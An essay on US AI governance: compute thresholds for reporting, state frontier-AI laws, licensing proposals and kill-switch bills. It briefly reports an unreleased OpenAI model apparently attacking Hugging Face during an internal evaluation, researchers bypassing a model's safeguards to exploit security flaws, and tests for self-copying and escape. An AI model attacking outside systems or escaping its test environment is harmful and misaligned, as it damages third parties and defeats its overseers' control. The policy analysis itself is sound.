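Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performs about 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so a cluster needed roughly 101,000 of them to reach the order's threshold of 10^20 operations a second. In 2024 xAI opened a data centre in Memphis with about 100,000, which by that measure could perform 9.9 × 10^19, just under the threshold. But the order did not specify which arithmetic to use, and the same chips work twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, which would have put the data centre well over the threshold.

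For models, the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per training token gives:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion in use per token | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | No |
| Hypothetical larger model | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |

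Meta could have used 2.6 times as much compute to train its largest Llama 3.1 model before having to report it. The threshold was almost five times the compute used to train GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates at 2.1 × 10^25 operations. The order was aimed at the next generation of models.

The biological threshold was a thousand times lower, and developers reached it much sooner. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, noted that a protein model called xTrimoPGLM had exceeded it by a factor of six, without any obvious jump in risk over earlier models. She also pointed out that a developer could avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data, because the model would then fall under the general threshold.

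### The case for counting operations

Heim and Koessler, both then at GovAI, made the fullest case for compute as a trigger. Its main attraction is that a developer knows roughly how many operations a large run will take before training starts, because it has to budget for the run in advance. Testing for dangerous abilities requires at least a partly trained model, and counting users requires a released one. An outsider can also check compute without learning trade secrets, because a cloud provider can see how many chips a customer used and for how long without seeing the model or its data.

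Training runs that use more compute also cost more. Heim and Koessler estimated that a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million and one of 10^25 about $7 million. They assumed a low rental price of $1.80 an hour for an H100, and their figure for 10^25 operations is well below the $40 million that Cottier and colleagues estimated for GPT-4's final run on older chips. Even at the lower price, a university department would not reach the threshold by accident.

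Heim and Koessler did not claim that compute measures danger. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction error, models with lower error tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to be riskier. Each link is loose. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each has a correlation of 0.8 and that each quantity depends only on the one before it. The correlation between compute and risk is then:

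0.8^3 ≈ 0.51

For that reason they wanted compute to serve only as an initial filter. Such a crude measure should trigger light duties, such as notifying the government and running tests, and the test results should determine the more demanding ones. They compared this to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they create, even though reaching that number does not in itself make a platform dangerous.

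*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes a similar argument, that the threshold does little harm when it covers a harmless model. The developer fills in some forms, and the government learns what is being built at the frontier. Until agencies can evaluate models well, the paper argues, cost and compute thresholds "may be the only tenable proxy available".

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) approves of how the order used its threshold but rejects using compute to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. Its argument therefore supports a duty to report at 10^26 operations, but not a ban at that level.

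### The case against

Hooker, who headed the research arm of Cohere at the time, called compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Cohere's models used far less compute than those of the leading developers. Some of her objections are much stronger than others.

As Hooker points out, neither the order nor the EU's law, which uses a lower threshold of 10^25, explained why danger would begin at that level. A reasonable guess is that the order's drafters chose 10^26 because it was about twice the estimate for Gemini Ultra and would soon capture models more capable than any in use. Heim and Koessler thought such models most deserved attention because their abilities were the hardest to predict. That is a good reason to set a threshold just above the current frontier, but it does not show that 10^26 operations was a dangerous amount, and it no longer supports that number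 once the frontier has moved past it.

**Better methods do more with less.** Hooker's evidence includes many small models that beat large ones. Llama 3 8B, for instance, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 22 times as many parameters. But the thresholds count operations, not parameters. Meta trained the small model on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developer used 3.5 trillion:

6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 7.2 × 10^23

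6 × 180 billion × 3.5 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^24

Falcon used about five times as much compute, a much smaller gap than 22 times. It was also a weak model for its size. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* responded to such examples by arguing that the best language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers would probably appear in the largest models first.

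Algorithmic progress is a real problem for any fixed number all the same, and estimates of its speed vary a lot. The UK government cited research suggesting that the compute needed for a given performance halves each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates from Meta's early LLaMA models that it falls four- or fivefold, with intervals that stretch from almost no progress to tenfold. Three years after the order, a developer could match the performance of a 2023-style run of 10^26 operations with:

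10^26 / 2^3 ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 or 10^26 / 4^3 ≈ 1.6 × 10^24

Either figure is far below the threshold. The obvious fix is to lower the threshold over time, but this would bring in ever smaller organisations because chips are also getting cheaper, with performance per dollar doubling roughly every two years. Heim and Koessler saw reasons both to raise and to lower the threshold, and did not settle which to do.

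Developers can improve a model without further training by having it reason at length, sample many answers and pick the best, or use tools. Hooker cited an estimate that some of these techniques improve performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. At the top of that range, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations would perform like one trained with 10^26, the reporting threshold.

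Heim and Koessler answered that large models benefit from the same techniques, so small ones were unlikely to jump ahead by whole generations. They recommended counting only pre-training, because fine-tuning typically added about 1% to the total and at most 14% in any large model they knew of. These figures soon became outdated. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, within weeks of their reply, and when xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it indicated that it had used about as much computing for reinforcement learning as for pre-training.

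Counting all stages of training deals with that part of the problem, but not with the computing a model uses once it is finished. Answering takes about two operations per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters that writes a million tokens of reasoning uses:

2 × 100 billion × 1 million = 2 × 10^17

That is two billionths of the 10^26 threshold, and a user can multiply it at will. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this threatens the whole approach, because a threshold that included such computing would depend on how people use a model and not only on the model itself. However, the essay also expresses doubt that a model at GPT-4's level could make good use of 100,000 times its normal computing. Regulators could add a second, lower training threshold for some systems. By September 2026, *Beyond Training* (2026) had found no regime that attached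 any duty to the computing used to run a model.

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the answers of a more capable "teacher". The student may need little compute of its own, and the order did not say whether the teacher's operations counted toward the threshold. A company that owns both models will probably have reported the teacher, but if someone else owns the student, the government may never learn of it. *Beyond Training* lists other routes under the threshold that Pistillo and Villalobos identified, such as fine-tuning a smaller existing model and reusing parts of one.

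**Developers can argue about the count.** DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts, a design that sends each token through only part of the model. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Counting only the operations performed gives 3.3 × 10^24, as in the table, while calculating with all the parameters gives 6 × 10^25, 18 times as many. The first figure fits the natural reading of "computing power used", but Hooker found that none of the policies specified which count to use. She also asked whether a product that combines several models should add up their totals.

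Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* makes a sixth complaint, that thresholds give developers one more reason to economise on compute. They do, but the reason is weak compared with the money developers already save by using less. A developer that halves a $70 million training run saves $35 million, far more than it costs to file a few reports with the Commerce Department.

Most of these objections matter less for a reporting duty than for a heavier one, since reporting a harmless model is a small burden for its developer. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is worse, and the critics have good evidence that this can happen. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that DeepSeek's latest models fell under 10^26, although US government tests indicated that they were far easier to hijack and jailbreak than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A filter applied before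 training cannot catch such cases, so the government would need another trigger, such as a test result or a large number of users.

### How many models cross the line

A threshold that covers two models is a different policy from one that covers eighty, even if the text never changes. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many would cross each line:

| Threshold | Public models in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% interval |
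|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 operations | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

The forecast assumes that total AI computing grows about 4.1-fold a year and that 30 to 40% of it goes to training models for release. It divides that share among models of different sizes as developers did from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90% of training compute went into models within a factor of ten of the largest. The forecast relies on a database of notable models, so it probably misses some. It also includes models released only in other countries, such as China, which a US rule might not cover.

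The two models above 10^26 operations in April 2025 were probably xAI's Grok 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, both released that February. In October the Carnegie Endowment still counted only a few such models, but expected other major laboratories to exceed the threshold soon.

Hooker proposed a threshold that adjusts itself to the models released each year. Kumar and Manning tested a version that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, and forecast that it would capture a steady 14 to 16 models a year through 2028. A regulator could plan its staffing around that count. Developers would find this threshold harder to follow than a fixed, public number, because a company planning a run would need to know the size of the largest run anywhere, which its owner might be keeping secret.

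### Fifteen months, then revocation

On 29 January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department had used the Defense Production Act to require reports from owners of large computing clusters and from developers of the most powerful systems, who also had to include safety test results. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also handles export controls, ran a pilot survey that year. The answers were confidential. Outsiders do not know how many companies replied, what they disclosed or whether officials used the information.

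Heim and Koessler wrote that, as of July 2024, nobody had officially reported a model above 10^26 operations. Any reports filed in the first months were therefore probably about computing clusters and training plans.

The Bureau of Industry and Security then tried to make the survey a regular requirement. It released a proposed rule on 9 September 2024, according to Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024). The rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), would have amended the bureau's existing regulations on industrial surveys. Companies would have reported every quarter and answered the bureau's follow-up questions, as Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* explained. The bureau kept the thresholds of 10^26 operations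 for models and 10^20 operations a second for clusters, but raised the network speed in the cluster test from 100 to 300 gigabits a second.

The public had until 11 October to comment. Omaar (2024), writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to the reliance on compute in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*. The bureau had not issued a final rule by 20 January 2025, when Trump took office and revoked Biden's order in an order that also cancelled many of Biden's other measures.

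The reporting duty ended just before the public saw the first models that clearly met the threshold, Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, which came out within six weeks of the revocation. Developers had been required to report planned training as well as finished models, so officials may have heard about both models in 2024. No one can say whether the reports on them would have been useful.

A final rule would have been harder to drop than the order, because a new administration would normally have needed another round of notice and comment to repeal it. Trump's order of June 2026 returned to a voluntary approach. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes it as expanding voluntary oversight of "covered frontier models" without requiring licensing or preclearance.

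### The number moves to the states

California's legislature had tried to impose much heavier duties at the same threshold. SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, be able to shut a model down completely, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. At Heim and Koessler's figure of $70 million for 10^26 operations, the cost test was the stricter of the two, and would have become more so as computing got cheaper.

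Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because small specialised models might be just as dangerous. He wanted regulation "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities" (quoted in Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*) and convened a group of experts to provide that analysis.

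Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which kept the threshold of 10^26 but dropped the shutdown requirement and the annual audits. An analysis for the California State Assembly called it a "very light-touch approach" built on transparency. This is close to what Heim and Koessler had recommended, which was to use a crude threshold to trigger light duties.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
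|---|---|---|---|
| State | California | California | New York |
| Status | Vetoed in September 2024 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

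For a model that cost $100 million to train, SB 1047's maximum penalty would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, though only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. SB 53's maximum is $1 million. A company could treat that as a cost of doing business, but California's attorney general would also be publicly accusing it of breaking a safety law.

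SB 53 places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025), the framework must cover the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and risks from models the company uses only internally. Developers must also report critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explained that the law also forbids contracts that would silence employees who work on critical risks. The law thus requires these companies to put in writing the kind of promises Anthropic and OpenAI made in their 2023 policies, and allows penalties for breaking them, although each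 company still chooses most of the content.

California also changed how computing is counted, adding fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications to the original training run, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Heim and Koessler had advised against this as impractical. California's choice seems better now that reinforcement learning can take as much computing as pre-training.

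California is less able to verify developers' figures than the Commerce Department was. SB 53 has no equivalent of the order's cluster reports, so the state has no independent figure to compare with a developer's own count. State officials also cannot adjust the threshold. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology will review it every year, but it can only make recommendations to the legislature. A Secretary of Commerce could have changed the federal threshold alone, whereas changing California's requires a legislative vote, which protects it from a hostile governor but makes it slow to update.

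New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. To close the distillation gap, that version also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to SB 53 and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million. The final act sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. A Michigan bill would use spending instead of operations, covering any developer that spent at least $100 million in a year and $5 million on a single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, which warns that differing definitions will make compliance harder.

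Illinois followed with SB 315. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, wrote in November 2026 that it requires annual independent audits of compliance from 2028. California's legislature wanted a similar outside check two years earlier, but Newsom refused it. In Congress, members of both parties have proposed compulsory audits, incident reports and ways to shut down dangerous systems, but Tam found that none of these bills had become law. If one does, it could override the state laws. Under California's SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services could instead accept compliance with an equally strict federal standard in place of its own incident reports.

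Ten months after SB 53 took effect, California was still working out how to apply it. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others, treats some basic questions as open: which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks must be, and how officials should sort the incident reports they receive. The state also needs more people who can evaluate models, and must ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents. Several contributors have since taken jobs at AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, and at the state's Office of Emergency Services, which suggests that few people can do this work.

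## Licensing large training runs

Biden's order let officials learn about a training run but gave them no power to stop it. Licensing would have given them that power by requiring developers to get permission before training a model, releasing it, or both. Five prominent proposals for licensing AI appeared between April and September 2023, and Congress has enacted none of them.

### Who wanted to license what

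At a Senate hearing in April, Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, called for a licensing regime covering both the models and the compute used to build them. His main concern was national security. Anderljung and colleagues quote him as saying that tools above a certain size and capability "can't be freely shared around the world, including to our competitors".

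Sam Altman's testimony on 16 May got far more attention. He proposed a new agency that would license any project above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. Developers would have to meet safety standards, for example by testing whether a model could copy itself and escape, and independent experts would audit them. When senators asked how to set the threshold, Altman said compute would be the easiest measure but he would prefer to use capabilities. He also asked them to spare small companies and open-source projects.

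Nine days later Microsoft published *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* (2023), which proposed licences for highly capable models and for the data centres where developers train and run them. A developer would notify the government before a large training run, assess the risks and test the model at several points. Microsoft rents out computing on a large scale, so the licences it proposed would have covered its own business as well as OpenAI's.

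In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, released a one-page framework for a law. They had led the hearing at which Altman testified. Under their framework, an independent oversight body would license general-purpose models such as GPT-4 and models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Developers would have to manage risks, test models before deployment, govern their data and report harmful incidents.

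| Proposal in 2023 | What would need a licence | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|
| Matheny, April | Models above a certain size and capability | Limits on sharing models abroad |
| Altman, May | Projects above a threshold of capability | Small firms and open-source projects left alone |
| Microsoft, May | Highly capable models and their data centres | Duties on cloud providers as well as developers |
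| Anderljung and colleagues, July | Wide release of frontier models, perhaps also development | Only for severe risks that other rules can't handle |
| Blumenthal and Hawley, September | Models like GPT-4, and models for high-risk uses | Audits by an independent body |

Only Anderljung and colleagues suggested a specific figure, 10^26 operations, and they offered it just as an example. The proposals also differed on whether models already on sale needed a licence. The senators named GPT-4 as an example of a model that would need one, whereas the July white paper said that licensing existing systems could impose burdens disproportionate to their risks.

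### Release or development

Anderljung and colleagues treated licensing as the strictest of three ways to get developers to follow safety standards. The mildest was self-regulation, with outside bodies certifying companies that chose to take part. A government could go further and make the standards compulsory, with a supervisory authority empowered to demand information, inspect sites, publicise violations and impose fines. For the worst violations, the authority could bar a company from the market. It might also bar individuals, much as US securities regulators can ban someone from serving as a director of a listed company.

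Licensing requires approval in advance. The white paper distinguishes a licence to deploy a model widely from a licence to develop it. In either case, the government could license each activity separately or license the company as a whole. A company licence works more like a bank's, letting the holder make many decisions without further approval as long as it follows the rules.

A deployment licence lets the regulator examine a finished model. But thieves can steal the weights before release, and the developer may already have given the model to its own staff and to paid testers. A company might also never release a model, and instead use it internally to produce inventions that it sells. Anderljung and colleagues therefore thought a development licence might be needed as well.

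The break-ins of July 2026 support that argument. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) noted that one of the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face had not been released, and OpenAI said the attack happened during an internal evaluation. A licence that applied only to wide release would not yet have covered that model. A development licence would have helped only if its conditions dealt with the security of the test environment, which nobody writing in 2023 emphasised as much as theft by outsiders.

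The white paper said governments should use licences only if there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other kinds of regulation appeared inadequate. Governments would first need to invest in safety standards, ways to test whether models met them, and staff who understood frontier models. The paper warned that acting too early could lock in poor requirements, and that regulators without enough expertise might come to depend on the companies they oversaw. Its suggestions for reducing these risks included using independent experts, rotating staff between roles, and requiring a waiting period before a former regulator could work for a regulated company.

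### A run of 3 × 10^26 operations

No 2023 proposal set out a complete licensing procedure. The steps below combine the white paper's safety standards with the advance notice Microsoft proposed. The example is an imaginary developer that wants to use 3 × 10^26 operations in a training run, three times the threshold in Biden's order.

The developer applies before it starts. It has 100,000 H100 chips, which together perform about 4 × 10^19 operations a second at 40% of their theoretical speed:

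3 × 10^26 / (4 × 10^19) ≈ 7.5 million seconds ≈ 87 days

In its application, the developer describes the hardware, the data and the abilities it expects the model to have, judging by smaller models. The accompanying risk assessment covers dangerous abilities, such as helping someone design a biological weapon, and controllability, meaning how reliably the model does what its developer intends. The assessors compare what people could do with the model to what they can already do without it. For example, a model adds little risk by repeating instructions from a public textbook.

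Inspectors then check security by finding out who can copy the weights, whether an intruder could reach them and whether the company keeps a register of risks and incidents. Officials could probably judge this part of the licence best in advance, because it depends on computers and procedures that already exist.

During training, the developer saves copies of the partly trained model, called checkpoints, and tests them. If the licence adopts Anthropic's 2023 interval of one test after every fourfold increase in compute, the last three tests fall at one-sixteenth of the run, at one-quarter and at the end. In a run of about 87 days, those tests fall on about days 5, 22 and 87. Three-quarters of the computing happens in the 65 days between the last two tests, so a regulator worried about abilities that appear suddenly would want extra tests in that period.

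Pausing training to wait for the results is expensive. At the $1.80 an hour that Heim and Koessler assumed for an H100, the chips cost $4.3 million a day, so a two-week halt would cost $60 million unless the developer had other work for them. A practical licence would probably let training continue while officials studied a checkpoint, and require a halt only after a worrying result.

At the end, outside experts test the finished model and the regulator decides on its release. Anderljung and colleagues gave an example of how the findings could determine the decision:

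| Finding | What the developer may do |
|---|---|
| No severe risk, even if users later improve the model | Release it without extra limits |
| No severe risk found, but notable uncertainty | Release it with close monitoring, perhaps for 12 months, and limits on giving the weights to high-risk parties |
| Severe risk in some uses but not in others | Release it with strong safeguards, such as checks on customers' identity and limits on fine-tuning |
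| Severe risk that safeguards can't reliably reduce | Keep it off the market, protect the weights and consider deleting them |

If users later discover a new ability, the developer repeats the assessment, and the regulator can tighten the conditions or revoke the licence. Revocation works well for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, because the company can switch it off, but it does not remove copies of published weights. A regulator would therefore need to be much surer of its decision before letting a developer publish weights.

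### Drugs and dangerous pathogens

Several supporters of licensing pointed to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a new drug before a company can sell it. The white paper cited drug approval as a precedent for a deployment licence, but the FDA also regulates drug development. A company must submit its plan 30 days before it first tests a drug on people, and the agency can block the trial.

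The fit with AI is poor in other respects. A drug trial can compare benefits and side effects in patients who have the disease the drug is meant to treat, but a general-purpose model has no set list of uses, and its developer may change it every few weeks. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell identified the difficulty of defining the product and deep uncertainty about the possible harms as weaknesses of the comparison. Review time is also a problem. The FDA aims to finish a standard review about ten months after accepting an application, and at four- to fivefold annual growth the largest training run more than triples in that time.

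The Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates pathogens such as anthrax and Ebola, is a closer match for a development licence. Anderljung and colleagues write that most people who hold the listed agents must register, follow handling rules, undergo security checks and accept inspections. A laboratory needs permission to have the material even if it never sells anything. Certain experiments, such as making an agent resistant to drugs, need separate approval.

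The government can list dangerous pathogens because biologists already know what those pathogens do. Officials licensing a training run would have to judge the model's dangers before it existed, or use compute as a rough proxy for them. They could adopt the pathogen programme's security checks fairly easily, but they could not draw up an equivalent list until tests for dangerous abilities improved.

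Congress created both systems after people had died. A bill to strengthen drug law had been pending since 1933, but Congress didn't pass a law requiring proof of safety until 1938, the year after a poisonous medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed about a hundred Americans. It extended the pathogen rules to cover possession in 2002, after someone had sent anthrax through the post. Supporters of AI licensing were asking legislators to act before a comparable disaster.

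### Would it work, and who would gain?

In a June 2023 essay, *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that falling costs would let so many organisations obtain capable models that no government could control them all. They wanted society to assume instead that bad actors will have such models, and to strengthen likely targets such as email systems and software. They also warned that licensing would concentrate the market, so that a flaw in one company's model would affect many products.

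The evidence on compute supports critics of licensing. If the compute needed for a given performance falls tenfold every two years, as Ho and colleagues reported, a licence can keep a capability scarce for only a few years. That delay may still be worthwhile if defenders use it to repair software or improve the screening of DNA orders. Anderljung and colleagues wanted such defences alongside regulation. The argument against licensing is strongest where a defence is available quickly, as with many software flaws, and weaker for biological weapons, because people remain vulnerable to a new pathogen even after a government knows about it.

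Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group fast.ai, gave feedback on the white paper and later published a long criticism of it, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argued that nobody can guarantee during development that a general-purpose model will be used safely, just as nobody can guarantee this for a computer. A regulator that wanted such a guarantee would, he thought, end up restricting who has the weights. A few companies and governments would then hold the full model, which they could adapt to any purpose, while everyone else used a limited version on their terms. Howard preferred to regulate harmful uses and keep development open.

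That risk is real, and a high threshold does not remove it, because the most powerful models are above the threshold. But rules on use do little to stop someone who intends to break them and has a copy of the weights that no one can recall. The disagreement is largely about whether a few powerful organisations are more dangerous than many small ones with the same technology. Testing the models available in 2023 could not settle that. Both sides could have accepted a licence that forbade publication only after tests had found a specific severe danger, although Howard would still have objected to giving officials that choice.

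In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2023), Guha and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, questioned whether a government could run a licensing system competently. They examined licensing alongside disclosure, registration and auditing, and pointed out that agencies lacked technical expertise and that there were no agreed standards for deciding whether a model was safe enough.

A simple calculation shows why this matters. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 81 public models will exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028. Suppose that two of them are truly dangerous, and that a test catches 80% of dangerous models but wrongly fails 10% of safe ones:

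0.8 × 2 = 1.6 correct refusals and 0.1 × 79 = 7.9 mistaken ones

About five of every six refusals would be mistakes, and there would still be a fair chance of approving a dangerous model. These error rates are invented, but nobody knew the real ones in 2023. Such errors matter less under a reporting duty, because a report costs little, whereas a refusal may waste hundreds of millions of dollars. Regulators could reduce the damage by approving doubtful cases with conditions instead of refusing them.

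In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) offered a partial answer to the shortage of expertise. They recommended that governments start by requiring developers to follow broad principles, closely monitor how they do so, and urgently build up their own capacity, then introduce more specific rules later. This assumes that a regulator can judge a company's safety practices before it knows enough to write detailed rules. That is plausible, since it is often easier to find a flaw in someone else's argument than to construct a sound one.

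Schuett and colleagues acknowledged, however, that broad principles give companies less certainty and are more expensive to enforce. If a licence is based on them, the uncertainty will be hard on a developer that must spend heavily before learning what "safe" means, and officials will have so much discretion that they may favour companies they know.

Many critics suspected that the incumbents wanted licensing to protect them from competition. OpenAI and Microsoft led the market when they proposed licences that their competitors would also need. A fixed compliance cost is a larger share of a challenger's budget, and a long review gives an established company more time to sell its existing model. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that regulation can increase incumbents' power even if the regulator has expertise. They suggested subsidies for smaller developers.

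The incumbents disagreed, though. At the hearing where Altman testified, IBM's witness preferred rules for particular uses of AI. In May 2025, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead. His reversal suggests that OpenAI did not see licences as a dependable way to protect its business, though it also shows that a company risks little by offering to accept regulation while legislation is remote. In September 2026, President Trump turned around the charge that companies wanted regulation to protect themselves, asking when industry leaders had ever called for rules that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy" (quoted in WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026).

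Licensing could be a good policy even if Altman proposed it out of self-interest. The suspicion that he did is a reason to scrutinise who writes the standards and how a newcomer could meet them. Neither Altman nor the senators had settled those details.

### Why it needed Congress

An American president cannot require a licence for a lawful private activity without authority from Congress. The Supreme Court enforced the need for such authority in 1952, when it stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. The Defense Production Act let President Biden demand information from developers, but it did not create a system for licensing their research. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has also required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency uses an old law to decide a question of major economic and political importance.

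Even a statute might not have settled the matter, because publishing weights may count as speech. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that requiring a licence to export encryption source code unconstitutionally restrained publication. The court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case before a larger panel, so it is not binding precedent. Judges might also treat a file of numbers differently from code that people can read. A licence requirement for training would be easier to defend than one for publishing weights.

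Licensing would have been the slowest of the interim controls. Congress would have had to pass a law and fund an agency, which would then have needed to hire specialists, write rules and consult the public on them before considering its first application. A company could announce a promise almost immediately, and the Commerce Department began demanding reports within three months of Biden's order.

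Anderljung and colleagues cited an April 2023 survey in which 70% of respondents supported government approval of certain AI systems before release. That autumn, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer organised nine closed meetings with executives and other experts. Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg objected to the secrecy at the time, and in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026) they blame it for leaving the press and public with little understanding of the need to act. The meetings led to a report that emphasised new funding. Schumer blamed Republicans for abandoning negotiations.

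In the following years, Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress. They concentrated on innovation and made no major push for safeguards, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, so closed meetings can't explain why Congress didn't act then. By 2026 lawmakers were also fighting over whether a federal law should override state laws. A single broad bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees because AI fell under so many jurisdictions, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

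The government found one way to take a model off the market without a licensing law. In June 2026, a Commerce Department export control order led Anthropic to switch off two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Roll Call reported that, according to Anthropic, officials had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get it to find and exploit security flaws. But the order covered only foreign nationals, so a company with good identity checks could have continued to serve Americans, and it did not stop anyone from training a model.

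### What later bills kept

The closest successors to a licence dropped the requirement for a developer to pass a test. In December 2024, senators led by Mitt Romney proposed an office in the Commerce Department to review frontier models before release, but the proposal lapsed when that Congress ended a few weeks later. In September 2025, Blumenthal and Hawley introduced another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme, and bar them from deploying a model if they refused. The bill did not specify what test result would be good enough for release. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day.

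In the House, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed licensing auditors instead of developers. Their June 2026 draft would have required companies with revenue above $500 million to hire licensed auditors every six months and to publish the results of risk assessments before releasing a model (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). The draft defined a catastrophic risk as one where weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or harmful autonomous action could foreseeably kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion. Most of these duties would have expired after three years.

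Obernolte and Trahan put the safety provisions into the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July as H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). An official in the Commerce Department would license independent organisations to examine developers. Because the government could revoke an auditor's licence, Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this approach, expected auditors to compete on accuracy and improve their methods faster than legislation could. Using outside auditors partly answers the complaint that officials lack expertise. But auditors that depend on developers for business may compete on leniency instead, and the government would still need enough expertise to detect lenient audits.

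The bill also includes an emergency power similar to revoking a developer's licence. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a company's development, deployment or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". A release licence would not have covered internal use. Fathom still wanted the government to be able to act earlier. The Hugging Face attack shows why, since the victim announced the break-in before it emerged that the agent came from OpenAI.

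Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day. The bill would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so in certain emergencies. Roll Call reports maximum penalties of $2 million a day for lacking the switch and $20 million a day for disobeying an order. The penalty for lacking the switch is less than half the imaginary developer's daily chip rental cost, but the penalty for disobeying an order is more than four times that cost, so a company would have good reason to obey.

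On 16 September, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, sought unanimous consent to pass a weaker bill that would have let companies decide whether to use a kill switch. Rand Paul objected, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul proposed a committee to study the risks, but Kennedy refused because he thought another study would cause delay.

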